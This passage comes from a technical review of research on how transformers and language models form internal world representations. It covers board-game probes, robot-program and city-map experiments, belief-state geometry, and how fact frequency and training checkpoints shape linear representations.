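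They then scaled each edit to the length of the activations and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength. The edits still worked at every size, but the trend with size was no longer statistically significant. The estimated gain was 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Tests of whether larger models make more use of their world representations need the same precautions.

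### A comparison from grammar

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a much simpler probe to study grammar in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. They subtracted the average activations for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. Because this probe does not search for the best weights, it has less opportunity than one that does to use a wider network's extra dimensions to fit chance patterns in the training examples.

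Li and Kim tested the probe on 67 sets of sentences, each about a particular grammatical pattern. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it clearly beat one fitted to shuffled labels. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest Pythia model and 94.0% for the largest Qwen3 model in the study. In a related experiment, size was the best single predictor of success they examined, but it explained only part of the variation between models: 59.0% when the probe used the end of the sentence, and 51.5% when it used the word that made the sentence ungrammatical.

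Li and Kim also compared the probe with the models' own predictions, checking how often each gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher score. In the smallest models, the probe did up to 13.4 percentage points worse than the predictions, while in some larger ones it did up to 6.9 points better. Part of the effect of size may be to make the information easier to read along one direction. A low probe score does not mean that a small model lacks the information, particularly as the probe used only the last layer.

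### Board games with equal width

The game experiments avoid the width problem by changing the number of layers while keeping 512 activations per token. Karvonen trained an 8-layer chess model on the same games as the 16-layer one, for the same number of passes. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained four models on human games of checkers. The table gives the best linear probe score for each model and for an untrained copy.

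| Game | Layers | Weights | Squares correct, trained | Squares correct, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1 | 3 million | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Checkers | 2 | 6 million | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Checkers | 4 | 13 million | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Checkers | 8 | 25 million | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Chess | 8 | 25 million | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Chess | 16 | 50 million | 99.6% | 74.7% |

Untrained models' scores barely change with depth, so the gains come from training. In chess, doubling the layers cut the error from 0.9% to 0.4% of squares, or from about one wrong square in every two boards to one in every four. Editing the model's representation of the board also worked slightly better in the deeper model, where 92.0% of moves were legal on the changed board, compared with 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

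Playing strength improved far more with depth than the accuracy of the board representation did. The 8-layer model won 49.6% of games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, and the 16-layer model won 69.6%. The extra layers probably contributed more to choosing moves than to tracking pieces. The 8-layer model's probe accuracy peaked at the sixth layer, and the 16-layer model reached that accuracy only around the twelfth.

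The checkers results show a larger effect of depth, but the effect shrinks with more training. After 300,000 updates, 99% of the 8-layer model's generated games were legal from start to finish, compared with 6% for the 2-layer model. After 600,000 updates, it was 100% and 93%. The models also went through their small training set more than 2,000 times, so some of the legal games may be copies of games they memorised.

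### How small can an Othello model be?

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained Othello models with one to eight layers on more than 20 million random games. They also varied the number of attention heads, the parts of each layer that collect information from earlier moves. In the smallest model, with one layer and one head, 94.9% of predicted moves were legal, compared with 99.9% in the largest.

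In the 8-layer model, a linear probe that classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was correct for 90.8% of squares after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth. First-layer accuracy was similar in models with one, four and eight layers. Adding layers therefore made the final board representation more accurate by allowing more steps of computation, without noticeably improving the early steps.

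On Othello, one layer scores 90.8%, only about halfway from Garg's 80% floor to a perfect score.

Hazineh and colleagues also edited the models' internal representations of the board. The edits changed predictions about as much in a model with four layers and one head as in the largest model, but had no such effect in a one-layer model. They concluded that the one-layer model does not use its board representation. Another explanation is that almost no computation remains after the model's only layer for an edit to affect.

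Standard Othello is too easy to reveal differences among larger models. The seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained all reached up to 99% accuracy on their test of the board. Cao and colleagues measured probe accuracy between 99.40% and 99.48% at three successive upper layers of a 25-million-weight network, so a larger model could improve on that by only about half a percentage point.

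### When more weights do not help

Stöckl trained small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on chess and found no clear effect of size. The differences between sizes were slight on positions ten moves into a game. The medium model trained on the medium dataset did best from familiar openings.

The comparison put large models at a disadvantage because all sizes trained for the same amount of time. A larger model takes longer for each update, so it gets through fewer games. He also had no results for the large model on the largest dataset, where extra capacity might have helped most. He measured legal moves but did not probe the models for the board state, so his results do not rule out a difference in representation.

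Liu and colleagues tested width more directly in their experiment with a point swinging along a line. They varied the length of the embedding vectors while keeping the network at two layers. The linear map of positions improved as the vectors grew to about eight numbers, then stopped improving.

With 7,000 position bins, vectors of 768 numbers gave little or no improvement over vectors of 32, and sometimes gave a worse map. This is more striking because longer vectors give the probe an advantage even when the embeddings are random. But a point on a line has only one coordinate, and a network that must represent thousands of unrelated facts may need more than eight numbers.

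### What size adds at equal width and data

The clearest evidence is from Karvonen's chess models, where doubling the number of layers removed more than half of the remaining board errors with the games, number of passes and vector length unchanged. But the improvement was only half a percentage point, and each size was trained only once. In Othello, the benefit comes mostly from the first few layers. The swinging-point experiment gives no reason to expect that width alone will improve a model's map once its vectors are long enough for the world they represent.

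Within the Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models trained on the same amount of web text yield higher probe scores. How much of this gain would remain at equal width is unknown. Finding out would require language models with the same width and training text but different depths, along with untrained copies of each for comparison. The test should include obscure places, since larger models have little room to improve on famous cities.

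## When do small models trained on synthetic data form a world representation?

To find out when a representation formed, researchers fit a new probe to each checkpoint saved during training. Probing only the finished network shows just how good the representation became. Small models and synthetic data suit this work because each run takes little compute and the program that generates the data can also record the true world state at every step.

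The two experiments with the clearest timings seem to conflict. The representation emerged in the last quarter of training in an experiment with a robot on a grid, but settled after about 15% of training in Park's experiment with city maps.

### A robot with five instructions

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer with 350 million weights to write programs in Karel, a teaching language that steers a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Some squares contain obstacles and some contain markers. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Programs are plain lists of these instructions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

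The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example contains the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. The text leaves out the grids in between, so the network is never shown intermediate world states, such as the robot's position after the third instruction.

In the test, the network had to write a program for each of 10,000 new sets of five starting grids and their final grids. Any program that turned all five starting grids into the right final grids counted as correct. By the end of training, 92.4% of the network's programs were correct.

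### Repetition, variety, then correct programs

Jin and Rinard call the first half of training the babbling phase. Accuracy stayed at about 10%, and the network's programs were highly repetitive. About a fifth of the way through, it answered every problem by picking up a marker nine times.

Even that answer is sometimes right, because the robot hides any markers on its own square. Nine pick-ups therefore leave the visible grid unchanged, as do some of the short programs in the test. If all lengths from one to ten are equally common, a count of the possible programs suggests that this answer solves about 12% of the problems.

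In the third quarter of training, the programs the network generated became much more varied, and it got better at predicting the instructions in the original programs, but accuracy rose only from 10% to 25%. In the last quarter, variety stayed about the same while accuracy rose to over 90%. Jin and Rinard describe these phases as learning the form of programs, then their meaning.

The network may have started slowly because it spent much of the first half of the run learning to predict grids. Ten grids take up at least 640 tokens and a program has at most ten instructions, so instructions make up only about 1% of what the network learns to predict. Consistent with this, the overall prediction error fell throughout the run.

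### Probing the robot's state

About every 5% of training, Jin and Rinard had the network write programs. They recorded its activations before each instruction and averaged them over all layers. From these averages, they fitted probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to its start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer 79.1% and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. The task is hard because the probe has to predict the state after an instruction that the network has not yet written. The largest probe also predicted the state two instructions further on with 77.3% accuracy. Knowing the current state perfectly and guessing that it would not change would score 75.6%.

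The scores were lowest in the middle phase and rose steadily in the last one. Over the second half of training, they closely followed the share of correct programs, with an R² of 0.90 for the linear probe, 0.89 for the mid-sized probe and 0.82 for the largest. These figures come from only about ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate. They show that the representation improved along with the ability to write correct programs, but not that one caused the other.

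In the first half of training, the scores were erratic and sometimes high, although the network could solve almost nothing. This happened because Jin and Rinard tested each checkpoint on the programs it wrote. If the network always writes nine pick-ups, the robot never moves or turns, so a probe that always predicts the starting position is always right. As the programs became more varied, the probe's task became harder, which can explain the dip in the middle phase even if the network lost no information.

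### Giving the instructions new meanings

A probe can learn a task by itself, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random labels. If the activations contained only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, a powerful probe could still compute the robot's position.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the instructions meant. One version swapped left and right, and another changed all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They traced every program again under the new meanings and fitted new probes to the resulting states. The new probes should do as well as the old ones if the activations contain only a list of instructions, and worse if they contain the robot's state.

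| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison because it doesn't change how hard the robot is to track. In the other version, the two marker instructions also turn the robot, which adds changes to follow and would make the task harder for any probe.

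Unless an obstacle gets in the way, the new path after the swap is a mirror image of the original, so a probe that can read the original path can often work out the new one. The drops of 1.7 to 5.9 points therefore probably understate how much the network represents, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

This gap between the original and swapped scores is a better guide than the raw score to when the world representation forms. It was close to zero during the babbling phase, when the raw score was misleadingly high. It became clearly positive only around the start of the last phase, then grew along with the share of correct programs.

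Jin and Rinard also checked whether the network could be recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the network never saw the result of running only one to five. The largest probe still identified the robot's direction 87% to 89% of the time after one to five instructions, about the same as after six. Recall therefore cannot explain the scores. But because the researchers did not test whether editing the represented state changed the next instruction, we know only when the information became readable, not when the network began using it.

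### A city map that settles early

Park tracked the networks that learned a map from geometry questions about cities. In the network trained on angles, the activations for different cities had no geographical order at first. Then, during a loss plateau, when the prediction error hardly fell, the activations for nearby cities moved closer together into clusters. When the error dropped, the clusters spread out into a map and the answers improved.

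The clusters make sense as a first step because most questions about angles have similar answers for two neighbouring cities. A network can therefore make rough predictions by treating the two as the same place.

The map was essentially fixed after about 15% of training, but the error kept falling and accuracy kept rising. Most of the later improvement therefore probably came from the model learning to calculate better with the map it already had. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still close to its peak then, so smaller updates cannot explain why the map stopped changing.

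Park judged this from plots of the directions in which the activations varied most, at six checkpoints per network, so small corrections to the cities' positions might not show up. Still, the networks trained on distance and compass direction also settled early, even though their maps had very different shapes. Park does not know what determines when a map stops changing, but notes that it seems to coincide with the first large drop in loss.

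### Representing uncertainty about the world

The robot and the cities each have a definite state, but in other sequences even a perfect observer can only estimate the state of the world. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied what networks represent in such cases.

The training data came from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and produces a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The network receives only the tokens. The main example, called Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. Each state has a different most likely token, which it produces 77% of the time, and Mess3 stays in the same state 90% of the time.

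A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows these rules, gives to the hidden states after seeing some tokens. In Mess3, the observer starts with one third for each state. After one A, the probabilities are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A makes them 97.5%, 1.3% and 1.3%, while a B instead of the second A makes them 36%, 59% and 5%. The general rule is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / sum(*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾)

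Here *η* is the current list of probabilities and *x* is the new token. The table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of producing *x* while moving from each state to any other, or staying in the same state. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this pattern in advance, so they had a precise prediction to test.

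They trained a four-layer transformer and fitted a linear probe from its 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities. At the end of training, the probe's output closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually and was blurrier at earlier checkpoints. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle. A linear probe therefore cannot produce the fractal from just any activations.

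The probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. This is almost inevitable in Mess3, because the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of the first state. A network that predicts the right next-token probabilities must therefore contain the belief state in some form.

A second process separates belief states from next-token probabilities. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Once the observer knows where each group of three begins, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the network needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.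 The probe's error again fell with the loss, which is stronger evidence that better prediction brings a better representation of the hidden state.

In this second network, the probe could recover all of the belief states only from all the layers together, so a study that probes one layer at each checkpoint could miss a representation that has already formed. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that the position within a layer can also matter. In a one-layer network trained on Mess3-type data, the activations formed a different fractal halfway through the layer and matched the belief states only at the end.

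In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the board, so an observer who knows the rules can be certain of it. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief state is then equivalent to the board. By this reasoning, a network that predicts moves well should learn to represent the board. However, it cannot represent boards the way a network represents three hidden states, because there are far more possible boards than activations.

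### Few checkpoint studies of board games and robots

Board games would be a natural place to test when a world representation forms, but there is hardly any direct evidence from them. 31 checkpoints from an 8-layer chess model trained on Stockfish games are publicly available, but no published study appears to have probed them for a representation of the board. There also appears to be no published study that probes Othello-GPT over the course of training. Most of the board-game studies compare a finished network with an untrained one, which gives no information about what happens in between.

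*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) follows a chess model's moves during training. The model first learned to move its own side's pieces, then to find one legal move, and later to give high probability to all legal moves. At each stage, it succeeded on familiar kinds of position before unfamiliar ones. Most of the change came early in training. These results describe the model's outputs, so they do not show when it began to represent anything internally.

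Joshi and colleagues also trained a checkers model on their synthetic games. Even after 600,000 updates, very few of the games it generated were legal from start to finish, but linear probes recovered the board from it about as accurately as from the models trained on human games. One wrong character makes a whole game illegal, so a network can represent much of the board and still fail this test almost every time. Using the first legal games instead of probes to date the representation would therefore put it far too late.

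The closest evidence for robots comes from *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025). OpenVLA is a model with 7 billion weights that chooses a robot arm's next movement from a camera image and a written instruction. It learned by imitating recorded robot data, so its training data were not synthetic. Because the image already shows the current scene, the paper tests whether the model's activations predict how the scene will change, measured as the change in the model's encoding of the image over the next 1 to 30 steps.

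On four sets of tasks, the best probes of the finished model reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. They always scored higher than probes that used only the image encoding. In an earlier version, v01, probes on the encoding sometimes did better than probes on the activations, and Molinari and colleagues found little evidence of a world model.

They conclude that the world model emerges with more training, but two versions are too few to show when it does. They call v01 an early checkpoint but do not say how far through training it was, and they do not rule out other differences between the versions. If the versions encode images differently, the two sets of probes were predicting different things.

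### Why 15% and 75% are hard to compare

Models in the robot and city experiments form a world representation at very different times when measured as a share of training, but at nearly the same time when measured in updates or passes over the data.

| | Robot on a grid (Jin and Rinard) | City map, one task (Park) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Robot's state starts to become clearly readable | Map stops changing visibly |
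| Share of training | about 75% | about 15% |
| Updates | 57,000 of 76,000 | 49,000 of 328,000 |
| Passes over the data | 4.5 of 6 | 6 of 42 |

The close match is probably a coincidence, because the updates differ in size. Jin and Rinard used 32,768 tokens per update, while Park used 128 short lines. But the conversion shows how much the percentage of training completed when a map settles depends on when the researchers stop. If Park had stopped after 60,000 updates, the map would have settled about 82% of the way through, assuming that the shorter run did not otherwise change the learning.

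The two events also differ in that one is the start of an improvement and the other is the end of one. The networks had to learn different things, too. A city's location never changes, and by the 15% mark the angle network had seen each city about 3,700 times on average. The robot's state lasts for only one instruction, so the other network had to learn a procedure for updating it on any grid.

Shai and colleagues plot the probe's error against the network's loss divided by the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, rather than giving timings as shares of training. A value of 1 means the network predicts as well as possible, whatever the experiment or the length of the run. Researchers can calculate the lowest possible loss when a known program generates the data, so the robot and city experiments could use the same scale.

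## When do world representations form in language models trained on web text?

Nobody can calculate the lowest possible loss for web text, because no known program generates it. Web text also covers the world unevenly. In Park's experiments, every city appeared about equally often in the training data, but in web text Paris appears very often and a minor star only a few times. At any point in training, a language model may therefore have seen many examples of one fact and almost none of another.

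A few developers publish enough for researchers to take this into account. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo language models with checkpoints, training text and tools for rebuilding the training batches. Checkpoints are also available for Pythia and for the models from LLM360, an open research project.

### One map for a whole relation

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used these records to study when models begin to represent facts in a simple, regular form. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital city and Paris. They analyzed 24 relations, including countries' currencies, companies' chief executives and stars' constellations.

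To complete "The capital of France is", a model builds a vector *s* for "France" in a middle layer. By the last layer it has produced a vector *o*, from which it predicts "Paris". The layers in between perform a complicated calculation, *F*. A linear relational embedding replaces that calculation with one multiplication and one addition, which together make an affine map:

*o* = *F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *W* · *s* + *b*

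Here *c* is the rest of the prompt, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a fixed vector. The same *W* and *b* apply to the whole relation, so they must map "France" to "Paris" and "Japan" to "Tokyo". This works only if the model stores the capitals of different countries in much the same way.

Merullo and colleagues calculated the map from the model itself, not from labelled answers. For each of eight examples, they worked out how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly. These rates form a table called the Jacobian, ∂*F*/∂*s*, and averaging over the examples gives

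*W* = mean(∂*F*/∂*s*)

*b* = mean(*F*(*s*, *c*) − (∂*F*/∂*s*) · *s*)

Eight examples are too few to memorise a relation, so success on other subjects is evidence about the model. The researchers used the same eight at every checkpoint, even when the model answered some of them wrongly. Wrong answers had little effect on the map's quality.

Merullo and colleagues scored maps mainly with a causal intervention, because checking how often a map gives the same answer as the model can be misleading early in training. A barely trained model may give the same word in reply to almost everything, and a map that always produces that word would then get a high score. In the intervention, they ran the map backwards to find the change in *s* that should change the model's answer, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. The score, which they call causality, is the share of these edits that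 change the prediction as intended.

### Counting what the model has read

The team then searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for the roughly 10,000 names in their facts. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Because they searched the actual training batches, they knew how many co-occurrences the model had been trained on by each checkpoint. They tested eight checkpoints, taken after 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens and after 1 and 2 trillion.

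The causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences in a relation (0.82) than with mentions of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Text that mentions France and Paris together seems to help more than text that mentions them separately.

Above a certain number of co-occurrences per pair, the average causality score exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treat as a nearly perfect linear map. This threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B (7 billion weights), about 4,000 for OLMo-1B (1 billion) and about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion. The researchers did not have GPT-J's batches, so for that model they used counts from whole documents and tested only the finished model.

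In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had good linear maps whether they had reached it early or late in training. Some relations below it did too, so a linear map is very likely above the threshold but still possible below it.

### A common relation and a rare one

If each country and its largest city appeared together 50,000 times, spread evenly over 2 trillion training tokens, OLMo-7B would reach 1,000 co-occurrences per pair after 40 billion tokens, just before the study's first checkpoint. We would then expect a good map at that checkpoint, when the model has completed only 2% of its training.

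One rare relation is between stars and their constellations. Their names appeared together only about 21 times per pair in the entire dataset. At that rate, the dataset would need about 95 trillion tokens to reach 1,000 co-occurrences per pair. At the end of training, only 44% of the edits for this relation worked.

However, the finished OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, even though it had no good linear map from stars to constellations. It may store each star's constellation separately, or compute it in a way that no single *W* can reproduce. A low causality score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the facts, just as a low linear probe score was for Othello-GPT.

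Stars are an exception. In the finished model, the causality score and the model's accuracy when given five examples differed by 11 percentage points or less on average. During training, the map sometimes worked before the model could answer the questions accurately. For foods and their countries of origin, 65% of edits worked when the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

These results suggest that in models trained on web text, when a representation forms depends more on how often the model has seen the relevant facts than on the training step. Frequent relations had good maps even at checkpoints where the model was still poorly trained overall, while rare relations still lacked them after 2 trillion tokens. There may be no single stage at which a language model forms its world representations, because each relation reaches its threshold at a different time.

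### Is exposure the cause?

The thresholds come from only three models, and the evidence is correlational. Frequent relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries, for example, appear in many more kinds of text than stars do, and this variety could help a model represent them in a regular way. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers would have to train copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often particular facts appear. Merullo and colleagues say this would have cost too much.

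They also tested the link in the opposite direction, using the quality of the maps to estimate how often a name appears in the training text. For relations left out of the fitting, the estimate for an object was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When they fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, the figure was 65%, compared with 42% without the map scores. But their estimates of co-occurrences were barely better than always guessing the average, even though co-occurrences had the strongest correlation with map quality. The link may hold for whole relations but be too weak to predict much about individual pairs.

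Co-occurrence counts also don't capture how the text presents a fact. Merullo and colleagues expect this to matter little, but the small networks that Behnia and colleagues trained often needed varied contexts to recall a fact reliably, so repeating one sentence may help less than stating the fact in different sentences. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation with co-occurrences was only 0.42. The counts are less reliable for these relations because a text can convey such a fact without using both of the chosen words.

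*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) provides more direct evidence that exposure matters. The researchers inserted facts into OLMo's training after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Merullo and colleagues cite it as showing that repeated exposure helps a model retain facts. It is evidence that repetition causes better recall, but it does not show that repetition produces a linear map.

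Models also learn to recall different kinds of fact at different times. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B on questions whose answers were places or people. The model first reached 80% accuracy at snapshot 5 on the place questions and at snapshot 14 on the people questions. Hakimi and colleagues think this is because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which leaves the model more names to choose between. If so, recall depends on the number of competing answers as well as on how often the right one has appeared in training.

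### A similar order in different models

If exposure largely determines timing, models trained on similar text should learn in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. It tested about 20 checkpoints of each model on 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as naming a country's capital or changing a verb's form. The other 38 combined simple tasks, for example translating a word and then reversing its letters.

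For each model, they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first reached 80%. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying and working out simple references came early, followed by changes to letters and word forms, then tasks that needed knowledge, such as translation. The LLM360 models Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber trained mostly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code.

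The agreement depends on measuring when each model reaches a fixed accuracy. When the researchers instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. A weak model can reach most of its best score early without being able to do the task, so fixed accuracy is probably the better measure of competence. But the tasks differ in difficulty, which could produce a shared order even if exposure did not.

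These rankings come from the models' answers. The study also found that tasks with similar activations improved along similar curves. The researchers used these similarities to predict the learning curve of a combined task they had left out, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. They did not probe the models for facts about the world.

### Features for academic subjects

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for changes inside Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, across 25 training checkpoints. They gave it 26,074 exam questions and recorded its activations at the end of each question. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from the final checkpoint. This small network breaks activation vectors down into features, and theirs had 512, with only one allowed to be active for each question. A language model then labelled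 the features with descriptions such as "Newton's Laws Applications".

The researchers applied the same features to earlier checkpoints and measured the share that were active. It was under 3% for the first 1,000 updates and rose by 19 percentage points at 5,000. It rose another 17.5 points between 10,000 and 20,000 updates, fell 32 points over the next 10,000, then rose 56 points between 30,000 and 40,000. By the last checkpoint, after 143,000 updates, it was over 99%. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first updates, but those for history, biology, chemistry and business became active only after about 10,000.

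These figures do not show when Pythia learned each subject. The features describe activations at the end of training, so an earlier checkpoint could represent chemistry in other directions and score zero. Activity in physics features after the first few updates cannot reflect much knowledge of physics. Exactly one feature is active for each question, so even a nearly untrained network must activate some of them. The subject of an exam question is also usually obvious from its vocabulary, so a network can represent the subject without representing the facts the question is about.

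Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, learned one list of features for three checkpoints together instead of relying on the final checkpoint. They studied models with about 1 billion weights from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families, and estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The table shows how the total effects of three features in Pythia were divided among the checkpoints.

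| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Features for particular words gave way to features for grammatical categories. Many features changed after 4 billion tokens, although the model's accuracy had already levelled off. In BLOOM, which trained on many languages, shared features replaced separate features for single languages. These findings concern grammar, but they matter for studies of world representations because a model can reorganise how it represents something without any visible change in its answers. Researchers who track a fixed list of features may mistake this reorganisation for learning or forgetting.

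The overall shape of the activations changes too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, estimated how many directions the activations effectively use in OLMo and Pythia checkpoints. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variation along direction *i*, their measure is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The measure is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variation, but only about 1.2 when one of the four has 97% of it. It fell quickly at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again.

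Li and colleagues also removed parts of the finished models' activations. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to 16% when they kept only the ten directions with the most variation, but stayed at 97% when they removed only those ten. Park could see a map of cities by plotting the directions of greatest variation, but in a web-trained model such a plot could miss most of what the model needs to answer factual questions.

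### Probes that detect words

Researchers have fitted new probes to successive checkpoints of language models since at least *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of RoBERTa. The most closely spaced recent measurements are in Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 updates from the start of training to update 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens.

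The probes had to tell apart pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs differed in a morally loaded word ("betrayed" versus "greeted") and others in whether an adjective was positive or negative. In a third set, the moral meaning depended on context, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The last set paired grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The table also shows how well a simple classifier did using only the words in each sentence.

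| What differs | Accuracy from words alone | Updates before the probe reached 70% | Tokens seen by then | Probe accuracy at update 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 2 billion | 96% |
| Positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 4 billion | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | 63% | 5,000 | 11 billion | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 13 billion | 77% |

The probe succeeded earlier when the sentences were easier to separate by their words. The order in which probes succeeded may therefore depend more on the test sentences than on what the model learned first. Probes for places could have the same problem, because the spelling of place names contains clues.

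In a better test for moral meaning in context, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the important words. Accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to 78% after 5,000 updates and about 82% after 9,000, then stayed there. A classifier using only words reached about 60%. The model had therefore learned, within roughly the first 20 billion tokens, to combine words in a way that carried over to new sentences.

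Since probe accuracy soon stopped rising, he also measured how much random noise he could add to the activations before the probe failed. After he adjusted for the size of the activations, the noise that the probe for morally loaded words could tolerate hardly changed between updates 4,000 and 36,000 (13.8 and 15.0). Without the adjustment, it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which made the probe seem much more fragile. Comparisons between checkpoints, like those between model sizes, therefore need this adjustment.

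### Possible and impossible events

Other checkpoint studies examine something closer to knowledge of how the world works. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent whether an event could happen, using sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, baking a cake inside a freezer counts as impossible, and baking one inside a sigh counts as inconceivable.

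For each pair of categories, they subtracted the average activations for one from the average for the other, then checked whether the resulting direction put new pairs of sentences in the right order. In OLMo-2-7B, the directions that separate inconceivable events from the rest emerged first. The model then began to distinguish probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

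The researchers estimate that the four kinds of sentence they wrote are about equally common in ordinary text, so frequency is unlikely to explain the order in which the distinctions appeared. The coarsest came first, much as Park's networks grouped neighbouring cities before they formed a detailed map. But finer distinctions are also harder to classify, so they would reach any fixed accuracy later even if the model began learning all the distinctions at once. Lepori and colleagues found the same order when they compared small models with large ones, and early layers with late ones.

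### Finding a fact in the prompt

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to a study of how models represent described situations at different training checkpoints. Zhou gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", and then asked about one of the people. A model could find the right fact by the person's name or by the fact's position in the list.

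Zhou tested whether the model used the name or the fact's place in the list by measuring how the activations changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, then repeating the measurement with the facts in reverse order. The two changes should point the same way (cosine similarity near 1) if the activations represent the name, and in opposite directions (near −1) if they represent the fact's place in the list.

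Zhou ran this test on ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens the similarity was 0.98, so the model was representing the name. By 42 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the way through training, the similarity had fallen to −0.61 and the model was representing the order of mention instead. It still answered only about half of the questions correctly at that point.

Zhou also tested whether the model used this information. He averaged the change in activations over many lists and added this average to the model's activations on a question about a new list, to make the model answer with a different fact. At layer 16, adding the average worked best after 210 billion training tokens, when the model gave the intended answer 50% of the time. Using the activations from a real question about that fact produced that answer 57% of the time. The effect at this layer then declined as the process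 moved to other layers.

The prompt states all these facts and none of them changes, so a model can answer without working out a hidden world state. Tracking a chessboard is much harder because the model has to work out the position from the moves and update it after each one.

### Place, time and changing situations

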